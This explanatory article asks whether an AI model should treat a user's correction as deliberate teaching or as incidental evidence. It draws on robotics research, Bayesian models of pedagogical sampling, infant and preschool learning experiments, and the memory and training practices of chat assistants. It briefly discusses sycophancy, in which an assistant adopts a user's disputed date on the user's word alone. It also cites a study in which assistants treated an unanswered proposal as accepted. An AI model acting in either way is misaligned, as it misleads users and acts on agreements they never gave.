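# Should an AI treat a user's correction as deliberate teaching or as incidental evidence?

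## What are the two ways of taking a correction?

A correction is anything a user says or does to signal that an AI system's output was wrong or unwanted. It can be a "no", a rewritten sentence or a click on a thumbs-down button. People also correct robots by stepping in while the robot acts or by showing it afterwards what it should have done. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats such "improvements" as a distinct type of feedback.

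An AI system has to choose between two ways of interpreting a user's correction. It can assume that the user chose those words to teach it something, in which case whatever the user left out is informative too. Or it can treat the words as one more piece of evidence about what the user wants or believes. Developmental psychologists study the same problem in children, who have to work out whether an adult is teaching them or just doing a task. Roboticists face it with machines that learn a task by watching people do it.

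### Two corrections

A user asks an assistant for a bread recipe. The assistant writes "one cup of flour", and the user says "No, grams." In another conversation, a user is writing a leaflet about a town. The assistant says the town's bridge opened in 1932, and the user replies, "That's wrong, it was 1934."

A user who says "No, grams" might be reporting a fact, that the printed recipe in front of them gives weights. Or they might be expressing a preference, because they own a scale and dislike measuring by volume. That preference could apply to flour alone, to this recipe, or to every recipe they ever ask for. If the message reaches the company that trains the assistant, it could even change the recipes that other people get. The *scope* of a correction is how far the user means it to reach (this output, this task, this user, or everyone), and "No, grams" doesn't specify it.

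Some users state the scope of a correction when they give it. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants only a code snippet, with no explanation, in reply to specific Python coding questions. That scope covers a request for a queue class in Python but not a question about the Haitian revolution. Requests that the paper calls near-scope are harder to judge. A question about good C++ libraries for trees, for example, resembles the covered requests, but the instruction does not apply to it. "No, grams" doesn't state a scope, so the assistant has to guess even which requests are clearly covered and which are clearly not.

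The correction to the date is less likely to be a matter of taste and more likely to be a mistake. The user may have read the plaque on the bridge, or may be misremembering. Perhaps the builders finished in 1932 and traffic started in 1934, in which case both dates are right but refer to different events. Or the user may know that the records conflict and want 1934 to match the town's other leaflets. That would be an order, which the assistant can carry out without changing its mind, by printing 1934 and mentioning that its own sources give 1932. OpenAI takes roughly this approach in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should warn people who are about to make a mistake and then let them make it.

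### Teaching or evidence

On the *pedagogic reading*, the user chose the correction in order to teach. On the *literal reading*, the correction results from what the user wants or believes, and the user did not shape it to inform anyone. The names come from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), which studies robots that infer what people want from how they behave. In that paper, a literal human pursues what she wants, while a pedagogic human acts so that a robot watching her will learn what she wants.

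Suppose the robot knows it may walk on pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either, so the robot learns little when she takes the pavement. A pedagogic human would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, so if she takes the pavement, the robot can conclude that grass is off limits.

On the literal reading, as the term is used here, an assistant treats a correction as evidence that the user did not intend as teaching. It might still conclude from "No, grams" that the user owns a scale, cares about precision, and probably did not grow up with cup measures. In everyday use, "literal" means word for word, and OpenAI uses it that way in the Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, when it warns against a model that "follows instructions only literally". An assistant that took "No, grams"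 word for word would change one unit in one line.

A user can want the assistant to fix something without choosing the words that will best inform it. Somebody with dough on both hands, for example, says the first thing that comes to mind. So a correction may not be deliberate teaching, even though both users want the assistant to change something and the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes improvements as most commonly given "with instructive intent". The difference is also one of degree. In the model of human behaviour that Milli and Dragan take from earlier work by Ho and colleagues, the pedagogic human adds her own reward to a weight κ times the amount by which her action moves the robot towards the right belief. When κ is zero she has no interest in teaching, and the larger κ is, the more trouble she takes to be understood.

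The two readings differ most in how they treat what the user leaves uncorrected. Suppose the recipe later says to "bake at 350 °F", and the user, who corrected the flour, does not mention it. On the pedagogic reading, the assistant can take Fahrenheit as approved, because a teacher who had looked over the whole recipe and wanted metric units throughout would have said so. On the literal reading, the user may have stopped at the flour, so the silence is weak evidence. The same applies to the leaflet's name for the engineer who built the bridge. The lack of a complaint is evidence that the name is right if the user checked the page in order to correct the assistant, but hardly any if the user just happened to know one date.

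The same point appears in research on language learning. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, consider a learner who never hears a certain construction. If the learner assumes the sentences are a sample of what the grammar allows, the construction's absence is evidence that it is ungrammatical. Without that assumption, the learner cannot draw the same conclusion.

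People can even agree on what silence means. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues told some human trainers that the machine would treat their silence as praise, and others that it would treat it as criticism. To perform well, the machine had to interpret each trainer's silence the way the trainer had been told it would.

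Users of chat assistants have no such agreement, but current systems often assume one. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of long chat histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches. In one history the user accepts, and in the other the user moves on without answering. When a matching case comes up later, the assistant should act if the user accepted and ask if the user never answered. Across four language models and six memory conditions, no combination got both histories right in more than 23% of pairs. These tests involve silence after a proposal, not after a correction, but an assistant that treats an ignored proposal as accepted is unlikely to be careful about a line of a recipe that nobody mentioned.

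The pedagogic reading can broaden a correction as well as narrow it. A good teacher picks an example to stand for a rule, so an assistant that takes "No, grams" as a lesson has some reason to use grams in next week's cake too. It therefore concludes more firmly both that it should use weights everywhere from now on and that Fahrenheit, which the user didn't correct, is fine.

### The same arithmetic with different likelihoods

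Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a learner should revise a belief in the light of evidence. It has three parts. The *prior* is how probable the learner thought a hypothesis was beforehand. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The *posterior* is how probable the hypothesis is once the evidence is in. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, write the rule, for a hypothesis h and observed data d, as

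P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

where the sum at the bottom runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to one. Nothing in the rule fixes the likelihood. It depends on how the learner thinks the data came about, and the assumption that a helpful, knowledgeable teacher picked them gives different numbers from the assumption that they turned up at random.

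Take two hypotheses about the baker. Either the user dislikes cups and has no quarrel with Fahrenheit, or the user wants metric units throughout. Give each a prior of one half. The evidence is "No, grams" and not a word about the oven. A user with no quarrel with Fahrenheit would certainly leave the oven out. The numbers for the other user are invented, but they show the mechanism:

| Reading | Chance that a user who wants metric throughout mentions only the flour | Posterior that Fahrenheit is fine |
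|---|---|---|
| Literal: people object to whatever catches their eye | 0.8 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 56% |
| Pedagogic: a teacher would have mentioned the oven | 0.1 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91% |

The priors and the user's words are the same in both rows, so the whole gap comes from the learner's theory of why the user said them.

Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, put that theory into the formula by writing the likelihood of an action as P(a | g, h), the probability that somebody with goal g would do a if h were true. They give the example of looking for good coffee in Paris. A tourist wanders into one café, a woman from your neighbourhood buys a cup in another, and a second neighbour, in a third café, catches your eye and nods at her coffee. All three have bought coffee, but the tourist probably chose at random and the first neighbour may have been short of time. The second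 neighbour meant her nod for you, so the third café is the most likely to have good coffee.

The date example works the same way, except that the assistant is now unsure what the user knows. Suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure of 1932 and gives the other 10% to 1934. If it assumes the user is a teacher who knows the answer, it might put the chance of hearing "it was 1934" at 1 if the year is 1934 and 0.01 if it is 1932. The posterior for 1934 then rises to about 92%. If it assumes the user has an ordinary memory, and might let a wrong date pass or object to a right one, those chances could be 0.5 and 0.1, and the posterior rises only to about 36%. The assistant should then check the date, but 1932 remains the better answer.

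An assistant that switches to 1934 in that last case, on the user's word alone, is showing *sycophancy*, which means giving a user's view more weight than its evidence deserves. The word also covers praise and agreement offered to please. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge such a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves right. By that standard, the switch would be sycophantic even if the plaque did read 1934, because the assistant would have been right only by luck.

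*Over-inference* is drawing a stronger or wider conclusion from a correction than the person's behaviour supports, such as converting every future recipe to metric because of one remark about flour. Milli and Dragan describe how a robot infers too much when it expects teaching from a person who isn't trying to teach, and too little when it expects none from a person who is. They also prove that one of these mistakes is worse than the other.

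### Conversation, memory and training

How much this matters depends on whether the correction is used within the conversation, in a stored memory or in training.

Within the conversation, the model bases its next reply on text that now includes the user's words. Shapira and colleagues call the resulting change of answer in-context updating. The model's parameters don't change, so unless something saves the exchange, a misreading of "No, grams" spoils only one recipe.

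A stored memory carries a correction into later chats. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, the system relied on strong cues, such as a user telling it to "remember" a trip, which is about as clear a sign of teaching as a user can give. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, in use since 2025, that goes through past chats and picks up context from ordinary talk, with no request to remember anything. Because this process also collects remarks that weren't meant as teaching, it needs a way to judge how widely each one applies. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that sorts corrections into task-temporary, scenario-specific and long-term. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for coding agents that keeps a correction out of the active rules until its meaning and scope are clear.

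Mistakes saved in memory are also harder to undo. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports tests in which agents that had saved a user's claim in their notes kept making errors in follow-up chats, and editing the notes worked better than withdrawing the claim in conversation.

Training changes the model itself, so it may change the model's answers to everyone. Much of it is *preference training*, which makes a model more likely to give responses that people, or a model of people's ratings, score more highly. In the usual version, as Stephan and colleagues describe it, an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model to score the preferred response higher, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

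Users' corrections can also feed into training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may use both chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on.

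A rewritten sentence fits the format of preference training especially well, since the user's version can count as preferred to the original. For the baker, the result is a pair in which the recipe in grams is preferred to the recipe in cups. The pair doesn't record whether the user was reporting a fact, stating a taste, laying down a rule or giving an order, or whether the user had even looked at the oven temperature in the recipe.

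## How do children tell that they are being taught?

A father who puts a lid on a pan is usually just cooking, but sometimes he is showing his child how lids work. His hands may move the same way in both cases, so the child needs some other sign that he is teaching.

### Natural pedagogy

The best-known account of how children tell that they are being taught comes from the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), they argue that human communication is adapted for passing on general knowledge, and that infants are ready to receive it. Their theory has three parts.

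Infants are thought to be sensitive to *ostensive cues*, signals that tell someone "I am addressing you". *Meaning as mentalization* (2024) lists three that may work from the age of four or five months: eye contact, the sing-song voice that adults use with babies, and turn-taking, in which the adult responds each time the baby does something. With an older child, saying the child's name or "watch this" also works. After such a cue, the infant expects the adult to refer to something, and looks where the adult looks or points. The infant also tends to assume that what the adult then shows applies to other things of the same kind.

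Gergely calls this last part the genericity bias. An adult who can only look and point can pick out one cup or one stove, but most of what a child needs to know is about cups and stoves in general. *György Gergely on genericity* argues that the bias leads infants to generalize from the single example to the kind. Csibra and Gergely think it matters most for customs and tools whose purpose a child could hardly work out by watching.

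An ostensive cue, which signals that someone means to communicate with them, leads children to treat what follows as deliberate teaching. The genericity bias then leads them to apply the lesson beyond the case at hand.

### The magnetic blocks

In *Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play*, Butler and Markman (2010) tested whether preschoolers generalize more from a demonstration than from an accident. An experimenter taught 32 three-year-olds and 32 four-year-olds that a small wooden block was a "blicket". Each child then made paper houses, which separated the word lesson from the next step and gave the experimenter an excuse to leave a pile of paperclips on the table.

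While tidying up, the experimenter picked up the blicket. With half the children, he said "Look, watch this!" and placed it on the paperclips on purpose. With the other half, he seemed to drop it there by accident and said "Oops!" The blicket had magnetic tape on one end, so it picked up paperclips either way. He looked at it, said "Hmmm" and put it down. Then he laid out ten more blickets, none of them magnetic, told the child to go ahead and play, and sat facing away for a minute.

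Butler and Markman measured how hard the children tried to make the new blocks work. A child who expects blickets to be magnetic should be surprised when one isn't, and should keep testing it longer than a child who thinks the first block just did something odd. Four-year-olds made an average of 9.25 attempts over about 47 seconds after the demonstration, compared with 2.94 attempts over about 25 seconds after the accident. Eight of the 16 three-year-olds who had seen the demonstration tried the new blocks, and none of the 16 who had seen the accident did.

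There were two other possible explanations. "Oops!" marks an event as bad, which might have put children off, and the deliberate version might have made a stronger impression because it involved more paperclips. Butler and Markman ran the experiment again with 64 new children. The experimenter now said "Wow!" after both versions, and the number of clips picked up was nearly equal (two in the demonstration, 2.41 on average in the accident). Four-year-olds made 7.63 attempts on average after the demonstration and 2.81 after the accident. Three-year-olds made 5.63 and 1.00, and 12 of 16 explored after the demonstration, compared with five of 16 after the accident. No three-year-old had explored after the accident in the "Oops!" experiment, so the word may well have discouraged some of them, but it does not explain the gap that remained when the experimenter said "Wow!" both times.

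Butler and Markman point out a bigger gap in their own design. The action introduced with "Look, watch this!" was both deliberate and meant for the child, while the accident was neither, so children may generalize from anything an adult does on purpose, whether or not it is meant for them. This matters for corrections because a user who isn't trying to teach still corrects the assistant on purpose.

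Butler and Tomasello (2016), in *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization*, separated teaching from intentional action in a study of 192 children in Germany. In the pedagogical version, the experimenter said "Look!" and placed a magnetic cardboard tube on some paperclips. In the intentional version, she placed the tube the same way but without making eye contact or interacting with the child, as if for her own purposes. In the accidental version, she dropped it. In all three versions she then said "Cool!", handed over the tube, brought out three others that weren't magnetic, and left the child to play for 90 seconds.

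Butler and Tomasello also varied whether the tubes had a name. For half the children, the experimenter mentioned "the doffel" in passing while grumbling about the messy table, and later introduced the other tubes as "more doffels". The other half heard only "more of those". The table gives the average number of attempts children made with the tubes that didn't work. Each average is based on 16 children.

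| Age and naming | Pedagogical | Intentional | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, named | 8.50 | 2.06 | 0.38 |
| Two, not named | 4.00 | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| Three, named | 9.06 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Three, not named | 8.44 | 7.31 | 3.38 |

When the tubes had a name, both age groups tried more than twice as often after teaching as after the same action done for its own sake. When the tubes had no name, the difference was too small to be reliable. So children distinguish teaching from merely deliberate action only under some conditions.

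Naming the tubes hardly changed what three-year-olds did after teaching, but it lowered their attempts after the intentional action from 7.31 to 4.13. Butler and Tomasello suggest that a child who has heard of doffels knows there is something to learn about them, and reasons that the adult would have pointed out the magnetism if it were important. They compare this to children who conclude that a toy does only what an adult has shown it doing. An assistant makes the same inference when it takes the baker's silence about the oven as approval of Fahrenheit.

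With 16 children in a group and wide variation among them, that drop alone would be weak evidence, but a follow-up supports it. In the follow-up, the experimenter said "doffel" only once, at the start, and never applied it to the tubes the children played with. Three-year-olds still made 8.75 attempts after teaching and 1.83 after the intentional action. Two-year-olds made 4.13 and 2.63, which is not a reliable difference. Two-year-olds seem to need the name to know which objects belong together, whereas three-year-olds seem to take just hearing it as a hint that there is something to learn.

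Children also consider what the adult is demonstrating. Butler and Tomasello cite an earlier study in which an adult deliberately showed children a sticker on the bottom of an object. The children did not conclude that the sticker was a defining feature of that kind of object.

### A fact about the person or about the thing

The experiments with blocks and tubes test whether children extend a lesson from one object to others. A correction from one person can also apply to other people, and the closest parallel in infancy is how infants interpret facial expressions. If somebody grimaces at a food, the food may be nasty, or that person may dislike it.

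In *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy* (Egyed, Király and Gergely, 2013), 18-month-olds watched an adult express emotion towards objects. The adult first addressed some of the infants with ostensive cues. Those infants took the emotion as information about the object and expected it to hold for other people, while the rest took it as only that adult's attitude. An AI faces a very similar choice when it decides whether "No, grams" expresses one user's taste or a rule for writing recipes.

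A learner who takes something as a personal taste can still generalize from it. According to *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* (2018), 13-month-olds extend a person's preference to other objects of the same kind, but not to other people. An assistant that did the same could use grams in this user's next cake recipe without assuming the user meant to teach it anything. It would need a better reason to change the recipes it gives everyone.

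An assistant can't simply copy Egyed's infants, though. They relied on whether the adult was addressing them, and a chat user addresses every message to the assistant. By the infants' rule, the assistant would take "I can't stand measuring cups" as a fact about measuring cups. It has to tell which of the user's remarks are lessons. Preschoolers have some of this skill. *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference* (Butler, 2012) reports that they could pick out which of an adult's actions during one interaction were demonstrations for their benefit.

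Background knowledge can narrow a lesson too. Gergely imagines a mother who is baking when her baby approaches the hot stove. She catches the baby's attention, points at the stove and makes a frightened face. The widest conclusion would be that stoves are dangerous to approach. But the baby has often seen her use the stove, so a better conclusion is that stoves are dangerous for children. On Gergely's account, the baby settles on the widest interpretation that fits the context, rather than concluding merely that "Mum is afraid of this stove".

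That rule for scope is definite, but it is risky for an assistant. An assistant that applied it to "No, grams" would start from "always give weights" and narrow this only if something in the conversation ruled it out. The baby has watched her mother cook for months, but an assistant in a new chat may know nothing about the user that could narrow the lesson.

### When infants mistake a game for a lesson

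Gergely accepts that the bias sometimes misleads infants, and gives a well-known mistake as an example. An adult hides a toy under container A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it under container B in full view of the infant. Infants around a year old often keep searching under A. Psychologists have usually attributed this to habit, or to an inability to stop repeating an action that worked before.

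In 2008, Topál and colleagues suspected that the adult's friendliness partly caused the error. Jacob's *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)* describes how they tested ten-month-olds in three conditions. In the first, the adult made eye contact, smiled and talked to the infant before hiding the toy, and 86% of infants made the error. In the second, the adult faced away from the infant, and 43% made it. In the third, a curtain concealed the adult so that only the toy seemed to move, and 36% made it.

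Topál and colleagues concluded that the friendly adult had made the game look like a lesson, so the infants learned something like "this sort of toy belongs under A" and looked for it there. Gergely calls this the "illusion of being taught". If that is right, the infants clearly inferred too much because they thought they were being taught. The adult was communicating with them, but only about where the toy was at that moment. A user who says "No, grams" about one recipe may likewise mean only that recipe. Gergely thinks such errors are rare in infants, who soon outgrow them, and are outweighed by how much infants learn from single examples.

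Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009), in *Comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation"*, offered a simpler explanation. An infant busy with a smiling, talking adult may form a weaker memory of where the toy went. In an existing computer model of infant reaching, they set the strength of the signal marking the hiding place to 4 for the friendly adult, 7 for the adult who had turned away and 8 for the curtain. The simulated infants made errors in much the same pattern as the real ones, even though nothing in the model represented teaching.

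Spencer and colleagues chose those strengths to express their hypothesis, so the match shows that weaker memory could produce the errors, but not that friendly adults actually weaken memory. Topál and colleagues replied in *Response to comment on "infants' perseverative search errors"* (2009) that the model was no substitute for their account because the two predict different behaviour in certain situations.

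Both sides cite the same finding about memory. Yoon and colleagues found in 2008 that when an adult addressed nine-month-olds, the infants remembered what an object looked like but not where it was. When the adult didn't address them, they remembered its position. Spencer and colleagues think this supports the idea of a weaker memory for place. Gergely, in *György Gergely on the A-not-B task*, takes it as support for the genericity bias, since an object's shape helps to show what kind of thing it is and its position doesn't. *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* (2023) describes a partial replication with Japanese infants, in which the adult used only eye contact. Infants who had eye contact noticed a change of object, while those without it noticed changes of both object and place. Eye contact therefore seems to narrow what infants remember,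 but these results don't settle why.

Gergely's best evidence against the memory account is a 1978 study in which the experimenters switched toys before hiding one under B. Four of 12 infants made the error on the first such trial, compared with 11 of 12 when the toy stayed the same. This is consistent with infants having learned where one kind of toy belongs, but they might also have found the new toy more interesting and so watched more closely where it went.

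Gergely concedes that the 2008 experiment does not show which general lesson the infants drew. It could have been about the toy, the container or the act of hiding. He thinks the theory need not specify this, because the scope of a lesson depends on context. That is a fair defence of the psychological theory, but it gives engineers little guidance.

### Teaching, or just attention?

Other critics accept that children respond to ostensive cues but doubt that evolution built in a special response to teaching. In a comment on Gergely's post about genericity, Dan Sperber, who developed an influential theory of communication with Deirdre Wilson, argues that addressing somebody always implies that you have something worth their attention. For example, if a local points at the clouds as you set off on a mountain walk, you gather that it may rain. On this view, children need no built-in bias to infer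 general lessons, because they are eager for reusable knowledge and a general lesson is often the most useful thing an adult could mean.

The psychologist Davie Yoon replied that it was hard to see how any experiment could separate the two accounts. Sperber answered that a built-in bias should produce more misunderstandings, because people would mistake remarks about particular things for general lessons. A designer faces a similar choice between giving an assistant a fixed preference for interpreting corrections broadly and having it work out each time what would have been worth this user's effort to say.

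The second part of the theory, about looking where the adult looks, has been challenged more directly. In the original study by Senju and Csibra, which *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (2020) summarizes, infants of about six months followed an adult's gaze after eye contact or baby talk, but not after a cartoon had appeared over the adult's face. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) tested a cue that grabs attention without addressing anyone. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman who looked up at the infant, nodded, shivered while looking down, or did nothing special, and then turned towards one of two toys. The infants followed her gaze after the shiver almost as reliably as after the direct look, but not when she had done nothing special.

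FORRT's replication atlas lists one later test of *Is ostension any more than attention?*, by Gredebäck and colleagues in 2018, and counts it as a success. Researchers have also replicated the original result with infants in Vanuatu. The two sets of findings are compatible because the experiments used different comparisons. A cartoon over the face may pull attention away from the adult, while a shiver draws attention to her. Eye contact, then, helps infants follow a gaze, but so does anything else that makes them watch the person.

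It is still unclear whether eye contact does more than get an infant's attention. *Do the Eyes Have It?* (2021), a systematic review, found only a few studies that compared eye contact with other ways of getting attention, with conflicting results. *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* (2025) covers several studies in which infants took in an object better if the adult made eye contact before looking at it. Eye contact without the look towards the object did not have that effect.

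Heyes (2016) gives the most thorough critique in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*. She asks whether infants reliably show each supposed adaptation, whether they inherit it, and whether it evolved specifically for teaching. None meets all three criteria. Infants like people who respond to them, but newly hatched quail also prefer a call that has answered their own calls. Adult dogs follow a person's gaze much as infants do. Babies may prefer baby talk simply because it is high-pitched.

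Heyes also questions a well-known experiment on copying, in which an adult switched on a light by touching it with her forehead. In Jacob's account, 69% of 14-month-olds copied this when her hands were free, but only 21% did when they were holding a blanket around her. A later study found this difference only if the adult had addressed the infants first. Heyes objects that in a 2013 version, the infants whom nobody addressed watched from the floor, two metres from the table, and may have seen the action less clearly. In another study, infants who had time to get used to the blanket copied the forehead touch just as often when her hands were holding it as when they were free, so the blanket may have distracted infants who weren't used to it.

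Heyes thinks children learn to be good pupils by finding that following an adult's gaze leads to interesting sights and that copying adults earns smiles and praise. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (2021) supports part of this, noting that nobody has yet found gaze following in newborns and that a learner can acquire it without understanding anyone's intentions. Heyes accepts Csibra and Gergely's idea that children often copy what they don't understand out of trust. She disagrees with them mainly about where children's sensitivity to teaching comes from. If it comes from ordinary learning, a machine might acquire it the same way, given enough experience of which signals come before a lesson.

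### Teaching makes a conclusion harder to shake

Even preschoolers do not always need to be taught before they copy or generalize. Heyes cites a 2011 study by Schmidt and colleagues, who found that three-year-olds imitated just as much whether or not the adult addressed them. Wang and Meltzoff (2020), in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, found the same with 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou, China. The children watched an adult do pointless things on the way to a goal, such as stroking a doorbell with a make-up brush before ringing it. For some children, the adult smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly, while for others she kept her eyes on the object and spoke in a neutral voice. The two groups copied the pointless acts equally faithfully. Whether the children had played with the objects beforehand did make a difference.

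Wang and Meltzoff had expected the warm manner to matter little in China, where they write that parents tend to teach more formally. The setting may also have made both groups' sessions seem like lessons, whatever the adult's tone of voice, because in each she sat down with the child at preschool, demonstrated an object and then handed it over. Wang and Meltzoff also measured copying, while the experiments with blocks and tubes measured how long children held on to a generalization that kept failing.

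*Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (Butler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) helps to reconcile these results. Some three-year-olds were shown how to use an unfamiliar object, while others only saw someone use it confidently. Both groups then watched a series of other people use it differently. Children in both groups objected, with remarks such as "No, not like that", so confident action alone was enough for them to infer a rule. But those who had seen the demonstration went on objecting for longer as one person after another broke the rule.

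This is the part of natural pedagogy that has held up best. Children generalize from what adults do whether or not they are being taught, but teaching makes them slower to give up the generalization. The evidence is still modest, because Butler is an author of all the block and tube experiments described here and the one on rules, and the groups often had as few as 16 children.

For an assistant, the equivalent question is how much contrary evidence should make it abandon a conclusion. If a user always writes recipes in grams, the assistant can reasonably start using grams without being told, but it should stop at the first sign that the user would prefer cups. If the user has said "always use grams", one later recipe in cups is more likely to be an exception.

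## What can a learner conclude from teaching that it could not from watching?

Teaching makes children hold on longer to what an adult has shown them. It also lets them draw conclusions about things the adult never mentioned. If someone who knows a toy well shows a child that it squeaks and shows nothing else, the child has some reason to think that squeaking is all it does. The child would not have that reason if the toy had squeaked because somebody knocked it by accident.

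This inference assumes *pedagogical sampling*, meaning that a helpful, knowledgeable teacher picked the examples most likely to lead the learner to the truth. In the baker example, the 10% chance that a teacher who wanted metric units would skip the oven was invented, but Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths provide a model for calculating such numbers.

### Reasoning backwards from the teacher

Shafto and colleagues give the teacher and the learner one equation each. Write T(d | h) for the chance that a teacher shows example d when hypothesis h is true, and L(h | d) for how strongly the learner believes h after seeing d. The teacher's equation is

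T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The teacher considers how strongly each example would make the learner believe the truth, and favours the examples that do this best. The number α sets how strict the teacher is. At zero, the teacher picks at random among examples that fit the truth, and as α grows, the teacher comes closer to always picking the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1, so a teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that produces twice the belief.

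The learner uses Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

L(h | d) = T(d | h) P(h) / Σ T(d | h′) P(h′)

Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who thinks the examples arrive by chance, work out what a helpful teacher would show that learner, then work out what a learner who expects such a teacher would conclude, and repeat until the results stop changing. There can be more than one solution, and the starting point determines which one this method finds. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through these steps in their heads.

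Suppose a toy might only squeak, only light up, or do both, and the learner initially considers each equally likely. The learner then sees somebody set off the squeaker by accident. The squeak rules out "light only", but it was just as likely whether or not the toy also has a light, so "squeak only" and "both" are now at 50% each.

Now suppose a teacher showed the squeak. If the toy only squeaks, the teacher can show only that. If it also lights up, the teacher can show the squeak, the light, or both. A learner who thought these demonstrations were accidental would believe the toy does both with 50% probability after the squeak alone, 50% after the light alone, and 100% after seeing both. A teacher who chooses among them in proportion to these probabilities shows the squeak alone 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 25% of the time. The learner's belief that the toy only squeaks therefore rises to 1 /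 (1 + 0.25) = 80%.

In the next round, the teacher expects the learner to reason this way. The squeak alone would now leave the learner only 20% confident in "both", so a teacher whose toy does both shows the squeak alone 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 1) = 1/7 of the time. This raises the learner's confidence in "squeak only" to 87.5%.

| How the learner thinks the squeak came about | Chance of seeing only the squeak if the toy does both, relative to a toy that only squeaks | Belief in "squeak only" |
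|---|---|---|
| Somebody knocked the squeaker | 1 | 50% |
| Somebody showed one of the toy's functions at random | 1/2 | 67% |
| A teacher chose it (one round) | 1/4 | 80% |
| A teacher chose it (two rounds) | 1/7 | 87.5% |

The accident is *weak sampling*, in which the truth does not influence which example comes up. The random choice among the toy's real functions is *strong sampling*, which makes the missing light informative even though nobody is trying to teach.

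A third round gives 91%, and further rounds bring the figure as close to 100% as you like, so the teacher's not showing a light amounts to proof that there isn't one. This certainty depends entirely on assuming that the teacher knows the toy and chooses carefully what to show. If there is even a 10% chance that someone with a two-function toy would show only the squeak, perhaps because she forgot about the light, belief in "squeak only" can't go above about 91%, however many rounds the learner works through.

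Shafto and colleagues treat the genericity bias, which leads children to apply a lesson to a whole kind of thing, as a prior about what teachers tend to teach, whereas pedagogical sampling changes the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A learner can use both at once, so a child shown once that a toy squeaks may conclude that other toys of its kind squeak and also that this one doesn't light up.

### What adults do

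Shafto and colleagues tested the model on adults with a guessing game. Eighteen students saw a rectangle on a screen and clicked on two points to help somebody else guess where it was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside the rectangle. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were in the band closest to the rectangle's edge. Other students guessed the rectangle from two points. When both points were inside, students who believed a teacher had chosen them tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. A learner needs six well-placed points to be certain of a rectangle, but one who trusts the teacher can make a good guess from two.

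In another experiment, the researchers separately varied how examples were chosen and how people believed they were chosen. They gave 28 people 27 cards, each showing a line, and asked them to pick three that would teach somebody how long the lines on "widgets" are. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line. Another 84 people then saw three cards, either picked by these teachers or drawn at random. The researchers told some that a teacher had picked the cards and others that the cards were random, whether or not this was true.

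In the laboratory, people who believed a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths as widgets. The range was narrowest among people who saw random cards but thought a teacher had picked them. Random cards tend to bunch around the average, and these people took the bunching as a hint about the limits of a widget's length. They inferred too much only because they were wrong about how the cards were chosen.

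### The toy with four functions

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, looked for the same inference in 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. They built a toy from plastic pipes. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. The toy also had a hidden button that turned on a light, a pad that played notes, and a mirror inside a tube.

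The experimenter taught 25 children. She said "I'm going to show you how my toy works", made it squeak, and did it again. Another 20 children saw and heard the same thing, but she then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With 20 more, she said "I just found this toy!", set off the squeak as if by accident, asked "Did you see that?" and repeated it. The last 20 only looked at the toy with her. She encouraged every child to figure out how the toy worked, then left them to play.

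| | Taught | Interrupted | Naive adult | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Different kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Playing time in seconds | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | not measured |

The taught children found fewer of the other functions. They also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so their shorter playing time doesn't explain the result.

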